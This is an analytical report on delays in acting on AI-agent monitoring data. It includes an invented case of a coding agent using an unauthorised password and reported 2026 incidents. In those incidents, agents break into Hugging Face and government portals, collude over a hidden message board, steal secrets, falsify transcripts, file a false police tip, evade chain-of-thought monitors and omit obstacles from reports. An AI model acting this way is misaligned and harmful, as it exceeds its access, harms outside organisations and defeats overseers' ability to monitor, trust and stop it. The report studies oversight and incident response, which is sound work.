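# Acting on monitoring data about AI agents in time

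## What does it take to act on monitoring data about AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a code environment or an account. OpenAI's first agent product, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a browser (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). Some newer agents work unattended for days or weeks, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

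When nobody approves every step of an agent's task, the people responsible for the agent learn what it did from monitoring data: stored logs, alerts from automated monitors, identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, and reports from people who noticed odd behavior. The data reduces harm only if someone notices the record, assesses it, and then stops the agent, warns anyone affected, or fixes the weakness that allowed the problem. This takes time, and the agent usually keeps working meanwhile.

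### Who holds the data

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out which parties can see what information about AI agents. The developer builds the model, or the software around it that feeds it prompts and connects it to tools (the "scaffolding"). The deployer runs the agent and serves it to users. One company often does both, and a developer testing an unreleased model internally has no outside users, so "operator" is a useful term for whichever organisation runs the agent.

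The operator can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, because the agent runs on its systems. It may choose not to store this data, often because business customers don't want it kept. The provider of a tool or service sees much less. For example, a flight-booking site receives a booking but not the instruction or the twenty steps that led to it. An affected party, meaning an outside person or organisation whose systems or interests the agent's action affects, may see only strange traffic and not know that an agent caused it. Governments depend largely on what the others report under duties such as Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites in its study of how to report security incidents with agents. If a user downloads a model and runs the agent on private hardware, no deployer is involved, and the user may hold the only log, if there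 is one.

An organisation harmed by an AI agent often doesn't have the fullest record of what the agent did, and it can rarely switch the agent off.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues sorted the ways of seeing agent activity into agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. How useful each one is for acting on the data depends on what responses it can trigger.

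An agent identifier marks an action as coming from an agent. It can be a watermark on an image, a header on a request to a website, or a unique ID that a bank receives with a payment. The operator can attach an "agent card" with further details, such as test results, earlier incidents or the user behind the agent. The recipient can then refuse the interaction or check it more carefully. If complaints about fraud come in, a regulator can match the ID to its card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. However, an identifier alone does not alert anyone to harm, since a correctly labelled agent can still cause damage. An agent that clicks through a website as a person would may also go unlabelled.

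Real-time monitoring is the analysis of an agent's activity while it is running, so that a person or a program can flag the activity or stop it. Chan and colleagues compare it to a bank suspending an account on suspicion of fraud. A deployer could similarly pause an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it. Because the monitor has to decide immediately, it catches problems that are immediately recognisable, such as a broken rule, a leak of sensitive data or a breach of a spending cap. It can miss a hiring agent that gradually skews a company's recruitment, because no single day's activity breaks a rule. Chan adds in a blog summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, that flags are most useful when a reviewer or another program can quickly assess them and decide how to respond.

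When harm is slow like this, people can examine activity logs, which are stored records of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool use. They can use the logs to start an investigation, establish which user asked for what, and find new patterns for the live monitor to look for. A log can't stop harm by itself, and it's available only as long as someone keeps it. Live monitoring doesn't require storage, so a company can receive an alert and soon afterwards have no records left to review. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's no-logging option for business customers held records for 72 hours.

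The paper says little about how to use all this information. Its conclusion grants that visibility is "not by itself sufficient", because the people whom agents harm may fully understand what happened and still lack the power to intervene. In the blog summary, Chan writes that widespread agents will generate a lot of data, that the relevant people need effective processes for acting on it, and that delays could be harmful at the present pace of AI progress. Neither text explains what such a process would involve.

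### One borrowed password, step by step

In an invented case, a software firm runs a coding agent overnight to repair a faulty data import. At 02:10 on Monday, the agent comes across the password to a supplier's database in an old configuration file. Nobody gave it that password for the task, but it logs in and copies the records it needs.

The log records the login, and at 02:11 an automated monitor raises an alert because the password isn't on the agent's list. So far everything has worked about as well as it could. The alert then sits in a queue until the morning shift. At 09:40 an analyst opens it and reads through the log, and by 10:10 she is sure that the agent had no permission. She can't end the run herself because a customer is waiting for the import. The head of engineering can, but he is in a meeting until 13:10, when he tells her to stop it.

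Containment, which means stopping the harmful activity and preventing its spread, follows within minutes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, says this involves revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queued tasks, and saving a snapshot of its environment and the logs for investigators. Somebody also has to find and stop any other agents it has started. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no method for telling when an agent had started others.

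But the password belongs to the supplier, and only the supplier can change it. The software firm can keep its own agents out of the database, but until the password is changed, anyone else who finds the same file can get in. The firm's lawyers clear a notice, which goes out at 10:10 on Tuesday and arrives at once in a general mailbox. The supplier's staff read it at 16:10 on Wednesday and change the password immediately.

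| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | the agent acts | the operator recognises the action as a problem | 8 hours |
| Decision delay | the operator recognises the problem | someone with authority decides what to do | 3 hours |
| Notification delay | the operator recognises the problem | the affected party or an authority receives word of it | 24 hours |
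| Uptake delay | the recipient receives the notice | the recipient acts on it | 30 hours |

The detection delay ends when someone recognises the problem, so it lasted eight hours even though the monitor fired after one minute. The decision delay and the notification delay start at the same moment and run in parallel, so the sum of the whole column is meaningless. The agent ran for 11 hours after the login (8 + 3), and the supplier stayed exposed for 62 (8 + 24 + 30). If the firm hired a night shift that recognised the problem instantly, the agent would stop after three hours instead of 11, but the supplier's exposure would fall only to 54 hours, about an eighth less.

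The figures are made up but plausible. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, first looked at OpenAI's notice of a breach almost 36 hours after it arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Changing the password does not change how the agent behaves. To correct that, the firm has to find out why the agent used the old password. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information within reach) and cognitive errors (what the agent misread or decided badly). In the password case, training may have rewarded finishing the job by any means. The firm may have given the agent access to more files than the task required. Or the agent may have taken the password's presence in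 the project as permission to use it. All three can be true at once, and they need different fixes from different people, since the firm can tighten file access in an afternoon but only the developer can retrain the model.

To tell the explanations apart, investigators need the prompts, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and a record of the tools it used. The record of tool use matters more for agents than for ordinary software. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on the views of 23 experts, points out that an agent puts together its tools, helper agents and data sources while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Computer security has long had standard procedures for detection, response, recovery and improvement after an incident, but *AIR* (2026), a proposal for incident response in language model agents,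 argues that these are difficult to transfer directly. Turning an incident into a regression test that every later version of the agent has to pass, a practice described in *SoK*, does seem to carry over.

### Stopping, warning and changing the safeguards

Stopping a running agent takes seconds if a program is allowed to do it, but hours if an analyst must first find the right manager. OpenAI's July 2026 post describes an automatic pause. A monitor reviews the whole of a long session and can pause it and alert the user, who checks what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Such a pause is usually easy to undo, so there is little reason to wait for certainty before using it.

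Warning others takes hours to days. The sender has to establish what happened, whom it concerns and how much to disclose, and the recipient then has to take the warning seriously. Recipients also need different information, so a notice written for one can be nearly useless to another. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a company that runs an AI system may have to disable an application or cut a compromised connection, while the model's provider may have to revoke access or roll back to a known safe version. An organisation under attack may need help with detecting the attack, attributing it and dealing with the police.

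Changing safeguards or rules takes weeks to years. When OpenAI's long-running model acted outside its limits during internal use, the company paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and replayed some of the earlier situations under a new monitor before giving staff limited access again. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, partly to extend its monitoring coverage, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Legislation takes even longer. Australia's government may introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age.

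A firm can easily apply the timescale of one of these responses to another. It may leave an agent running for weeks because it wants to find the root cause before pausing it. But if the firm pauses the agent and does nothing more, it can expect the same failure in the next run, because the training and the file with the password haven't changed.

### Does data help if nobody acts on it?

The central claim is that monitoring data reduces little risk without people who are able and authorised to act on it. Kolt, a legal scholar who compares AI agents with human agents such as employees and trustees, says that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them.

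In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting on an improvised message board, as well as cases of internet access that the rules of the test did not allow. According to the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what it meant. Evaluations resumed, and within days agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Because a team had already seen the message board, collecting data wasn't the main problem in that case. There seems to have been no route from that team to the people who could have kept the tests from restarting.

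There is also no settled view of whose job this is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), still lists who should monitor, and when, as open questions. It also lists barriers such as staffing and cost.

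A log can be useful even when nobody is reading it, which is the best argument against the central claim. People who know about the log may behave better, investigators can consult it later, and researchers can search it for patterns.

Deterrence looks like the weakest of these, at least for the agent itself. Kolt notes that monitoring may change an agent's behaviour, but the studies he cites are management research on human agents. In the same article, he explains that AI agents by default place no value on money or personal freedom, so there is not much to threaten them with. An unread log may well deter an employee from misusing an agent, but it has no comparable effect on the model, and nobody uses it to train the model either. Rao and colleagues report that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use and that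 their good behaviour under observation is unreliable.

For attribution and research, monitoring data can still be useful after an incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed stored reasoning and actions and found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Apparently hopeless tasks had helped to drive the behaviour. A live alert would probably not have revealed this, and it is useful to anyone who designs the next evaluation.

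Somebody did read those records, but late. Reading logs late is much better than not reading them, and it is a good reason to keep them, though it would not have helped the supplier with the open database. Keeping logs also has a drawback. Chan and colleagues warn that information about an agent's activities can amount to information about its user, which companies or governments could abuse. A log that no one opens carries the same risk, and its benefit is a deterrent that may not work on the agent at all.

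## How much does a delay cost?

A response can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. In the invented case, the agent had copied records from the supplier's database by the time the software firm stopped it, and stopping it did not remove the copies. So the harm a delay allows depends on how much harm is still to come when the delay begins and how fast it arrives.

### What a response can still prevent

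Some harm is immediate and irreversible. If an agent emails a trade secret to a competitor or wipes a disk that has no backup, nearly all the damage happens within seconds, and reacting in a minute rather than a month does little to reduce it. The operator can only avoid this damage by preventing the action, for example by keeping the secret out of the agent's reach or having a person approve each deletion. A quick response is still valuable because it may stop the agent from doing the same thing again.

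Other harm accumulates, and if the rate is constant, the harm is the rate multiplied by the delay. Suppose an agent copies customer records it has no right to see, at 500 an hour. A three-hour delay in the decision lets it copy 1,500 records, whether the time is spent in a review queue or looking for the right manager.

The hiring agent that gradually skews a company's recruitment also does harm that accumulates, but slowly. Each extra day leads to a few more unfair rejections, so the employer can reasonably spend a week checking whether the pattern is real. However, harm this slow can easily go unnoticed for a year.

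The supplier's exposed database is a bit different, because the harm is possible rather than certain. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that a stranger finds the old password and takes the records. Over the 62 hours of exposure, the chance of a theft is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.99^62). If the supplier had read the notice as soon as it arrived, the chance over the resulting 32 hours of exposure would have been about 28 per cent. The early hours matter most, because a thief who already has the records does little more damage by taking them again.

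### When the rate of harm grows

A constant rate is a good enough assumption for a delay of hours. Over months, operators switch to more capable models and run more of them, so the rate of harm may rise while everyone waits. Suppose it starts at h per day and doubles every T days. After t days the rate is h · 2^(t/T), and adding it up over a delay of D days (integrating from 0 to D) gives:

harm = h · (T / ln 2) · (2^(D/T) − 1)

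Here ln 2 is about 0.693. At a constant rate the harm would be h · D. The ratio of the two harms depends only on how many doublings fit into the delay, because h cancels out.

With a doubling time of 122 days (about four months) and a delay of 84 days, the length of one of the delays in the Services Australia case, D/T is 0.689 and 2^0.689 is 1.612. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 122/0.693 gives about 107.7. The 84-day delay is therefore equivalent to about 107.7 days at the starting rate, which is 28 per cent more than 84.

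Writing a rule or a technical standard could plausibly take 18 months (548 days). In that time the daily harm doubles about 4.5 times, reaching 22.5 times its starting level. The total harm equals about 3,784 days of harm at the starting rate, nearly seven times the 548 days' worth that a constant rate would give.

| Doubling time | Total over 84 days, against a constant rate | Total over 18 months, against a constant rate | Delay at which growth doubles the total |
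|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.41 times | 16.5 times | 161 days |
| 110 days | 1.32 times | 8.9 times | 199 days |
| 122 days | 1.28 times | 6.9 times | 221 days |
| 196 days | 1.16 times | 3.1 times | 355 days |

The choice of doubling time changes the 84-day result only modestly, but it changes the 18-month result by a factor of five.

Growth barely matters within a single incident. Over the supplier's 62 hours it would add 0.7 per cent, and even that is too high, since the same model usually keeps running throughout. The size of h matters much more. It is roughly the number of agents times the actions each one takes per hour times the average harm per action, so running four agents instead of one quadruples the harm for a delay of any length.

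Running several agents at once is already normal in some places. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's own figures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An operator can therefore limit the damage from one bad night by capping the number of agents and how quickly they can act, and by shortening the time before somebody stops them.

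The opposite is true for rules and standards. If the rate of harm doubles every 122 days, finishing an 18-month process four months early avoids 52 per cent of the harm, compared with 22 per cent if the rate is constant. Harm is concentrated in the last months, which is the basic reason to want rules that officials can update without starting again.

### How fast do agents' abilities double?

The figures in the table come from measurements of the length of task that AI agents can complete. Nobody has measured a doubling time for harm from agents. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. It describes how hard a task the model can manage,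 and METR warns that it is not how long an agent can run unattended.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the full series since 2019, in which the estimates for three old models come from an earlier set of tasks. It was 131 days for models since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024, with no range given.

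The 89-day figure is somewhat uncertain. METR's previous version of the measurement, which used different tasks, different testing software and more models, gave 109 days. For the new version, METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks are too short for the newest models.

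The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures something similar for cyberattack skills, at a stricter 80 per cent success rate. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend. It also reran METR's software data at 80 per cent success and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or four months with Mythos Preview included. The worked cases use the four-month figure, converted to 122 days.

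AISI's test is limited because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also lets a model process at most 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task, so the results are comparable but understate what the models can do. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction".

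METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks models can complete now doubles about every 110 days, and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse on tasks where no program could check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

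METR's trend rests on many estimated task times, but it is probably reliable enough for the formula. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A plausible systematic error would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variant, and the comparison with a constant rate uses only the doubling time. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

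A doubling of task length also represents different amounts of progress at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

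Data on real work pose the most serious challenge to the short doubling times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam calculates from figures published by Google and OpenAI that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments of his own, 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, forecasters' estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

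OpenAI's own summary of its data sounds more impressive. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Both results can be true, because a model can improve a lot on long tasks and still fail too many short ones to reach 80 per cent. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, which would distort either figure.

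If Naam is right about growth on real work, the argument about rules is weaker. Growth at least doubles the cost of an 18-month delay only if the doubling time is below about 300 days. All the measured values are well below that. With a doubling time of two years, growth would add only 31 per cent to the cost, and a slow standard would be a much smaller problem. For software and cyber tasks, 122 days seems a fair middle value. For messier work, nobody has a reliable doubling time.

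### Task length is not a measure of harm

Even a perfect measurement of task length would not show how fast harm grows. A more capable agent can do more damage with a stolen password, but it may also make fewer of the mistakes that lead it to use one. The harm depends on what access people give the agent and how well others defend their systems. AISI tests models on small simulated networks without active defences, and it says its results don't show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

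Growth in the number of agents, by contrast, increases the harm from a delay. According to the same Russian report, agents' working time at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and no time horizon includes that growth. Total harm is the number of agents multiplied by the harm per agent, so their growth rates add up. If each doubled every 122 days, total harm would double every 61 days, and an 18-month delay would cause about 81 times as much harm as it would if the rate of harm stayed constant. That is hard to believe as a forecast, since companies and governments would surely react long before the 18 months ended, but it shows how much the result depends on an assumption that nobody has tested.

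An operator can use the formula to find out which delays are worth shortening. It can estimate h from its own logs by counting agents, actions and past damage, then recalculate with several doubling times, including an infinite one, to see whether its plans would change. Plans for anything that takes less than a week almost certainly won't change.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Delay also makes the monitoring data less useful. Logs record what a particular model did, and by the time someone acts on them, the operator may be running a newer model.

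OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. The newer model did about as well on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, according to the OpenAI document quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. An engineer who had tuned such a monitor on GPT-6 Astra's logs could not assume it would work as well on the new model. Findings about GPT-6 Astra that took 84 days to reach that engineer could easily have arrived after GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

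Forecasts go out of date in the same way. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down, so it matters how much a model can work out without writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes without writing its reasoning down, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every year. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, describes its result for the September model as in line with an AISI estimate of 30 minutes, although AISI measured only mathematics. A monitoring plan that relied on the earlier forecast would have been out of date within months.

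A finding can become outdated even when the model's name stays the same. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a checkpoint of the model saved later in training. In three of ten attempts, this checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some models. Its staff spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anything that doubles every 122 days grows by 56 per cent in that time. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and METR attributed the difference to newer, unreleased models in its data. Outsiders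 can't check METR's figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If the figure is roughly right, the time between a finding and the next model may keep shrinking. Rodriguez worries in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster round of development leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next one.

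Old monitoring data can still be useful. A log showing that an agent can break out of a test environment will probably stay relevant, because later models are usually at least as capable, so operators should be slow to discard it. A test in which the agent failed to break out goes out of date sooner, and operators should be quick to repeat it.

Many lessons also have little to do with the model. In the password case, the old configuration file would be a danger with any agent or a dishonest employee, and the supplier's unread mailbox would delay a warning about any intruder. These weaknesses last until somebody fixes them, whereas the agent's reason for using the password may disappear with the next round of training. Fixing the file or the mailbox is worthwhile even if the log that revealed the problem is a year old.

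A stronger agent may sometimes find a way around an access limit that stopped its predecessor. Even then, the firm is better off improving an existing limit than starting without one, and it can set a limit before it has worked out why the agent misbehaved.

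## Where was time lost in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In 2026, AI companies and the organisations their agents broke into published enough dates to measure the four delays in real incidents. In two of the best-documented cases, the company running the agent took 55 and 72 days to notice what the agent had done. In the most serious case, staff had seen parts of the problem weeks beforehand, but the tests continued.

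### Services Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent reached four Australian government systems in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

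OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, about 55 days later. The team found the breach while reviewing 50 petabytes of past data after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. Its email arrived at 2:42 am local time on 10 September, at an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team checked that inbox once a day and got to the message at 2:12 pm on Friday 11 September. On Monday it began validating the report, and repairs were under way. On Tuesday it confirmed the weakness and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the country's cyber security centre. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI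 had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia didn't contact the company for details until 22 September, Bot Mutiny reports.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, admitted that the agency could manage its inbox better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Both criticisms are fair, but OpenAI's delay was much longer. The portal had been open for about 88 days when repairs were under way, and only the last four came after the email. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved at most a day and a half.

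OpenAI says it waited to inform the agencies because it wanted to complete its investigation and give them a detailed account. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, added that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he apologised and conceded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

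The email's content supports that concession. It named the affected statistics page, described the weakness and said that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patient records. Ruling out such access may well have taken weeks, but Services Australia needed only the name of the page and a description of the weakness to start fixing it, and OpenAI could have sent those in August.

In OpenAI's favour, it did send the email. The company agreed at the hearing that the breach might not have come to light without it (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion on its own in 84 days.

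Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. Nine days later, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that it contacts an organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified something. Unlike Kwon's promise, Lehane's rule could still let a team spend a month becoming confident before it notified anyone. An Australian government review has since recommended mandatory reporting within fixed deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

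A wait this long also puts the victim's own evidence at risk. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company writes that organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, its records of 18 June would have expired on 16 September, one day after it confirmed the weakness.

### Hugging Face

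OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol when agents running on the two models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had improvised a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board.

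OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Signal | Who read it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent uses a message board, and agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | On-call responders, who trace it to the hacking tests and the message board | They advise that the run can continue |
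| 4–5 July | A shared server fails, and a monitoring alert follows | Incident responders, who find that agents had taken control of the server | They take it offline and block the weaknesses they know of; tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI staff | They contact Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
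| 19 July | The security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | They begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials match those in Hugging Face's investigation | Both companies | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |

The alert on 27 June came about a day after agents had taken control of the shared server, so detection was fairly quick. The responders also identified the message board. They probably decided quickly to let the run continue, but that decision was wrong, and measuring delays would not reveal the mistake. The decision is easier to criticise now than it would have been then, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking and the activity the responders had traced was inside OpenAI's own network.

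The response on 5 July was much more forceful. Responders took the server offline that day and had a rebuilt one running by the early hours of 6 July. They had closed one route but had not changed the agents' behaviour, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Later that day, the agents set up a new message board. METR found that more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages within a few hours of the main board's start. About 60 hours passed between the first message on the new board and the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers, so anyone who had known where to look would have had more than two days to stop the tests.

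OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That's plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the people who received the alert of 27 June let the run continue, so a faster alert would have helped only if they had decided differently.

The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. That is a short time for an investigation, but the agents used it to get much deeper into OpenAI's systems. They read 956 stored secrets belonging to the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of the machine they were running on and created an administrator account for themselves.

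#### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own systems, using AI models to sort security alerts that together pointed to an intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). At that average rate of about 160 an hour, the agents would take about 1,600 actions in a ten-hour night with nobody watching. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that weekend cover was a weakness, although the company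 doesn't say how long any alert waited.

OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face on the same day, so almost all of the delay came before then. By that day, the attack had been over for a week and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials. The notice helped both companies work out what had happened, but it came too late to limit the attack.

#### How far outsiders checked this

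Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the text notes every redaction that was important to the conclusions.

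METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident or responded to it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR to analyze only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript it read dates from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the observation in May, and OpenAI's report is the only source for who read which signal.

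The two investigations also differ on how trustworthy the logs were. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be right if the investigations examined different copies of the logs or different runs. Even so, an investigator who relies on an agent's transcript should compare it with records that the agent could not edit.

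### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model interacted with randomly selected websites. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

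The police called the delay "unacceptable", although it did little damage because their spam filter had caught the tip and no investigator saw it. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and then each day of delay would have mattered.

More worryingly, Anthropic shut down the testing process only after the discovery. It was apparently still in use more than two months after the false tip, so the model could have submitted false information to other websites in the meantime.

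Anthropic took nine days to send the notification. That is much shorter than OpenAI's 29 days, but still long for what was essentially an instruction to ignore the tip. Anthropic did not need to understand the model's behaviour before sending it.

### Cases with fewer public dates

Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations during security tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, three to four months after the first one in April. TechRadar explains that the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. A monitor looking for disobedient agents could easily miss these breaches, because the test required the models to attack a simulated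 company.

Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to the same article, an opinion piece by someone who sells security products. "Confirm" is ambiguous, because Google may have needed four months to find the breach, or it may have known much earlier and said nothing. A faster search would have helped the affected companies in the first case, and earlier notice would have helped them in the second.

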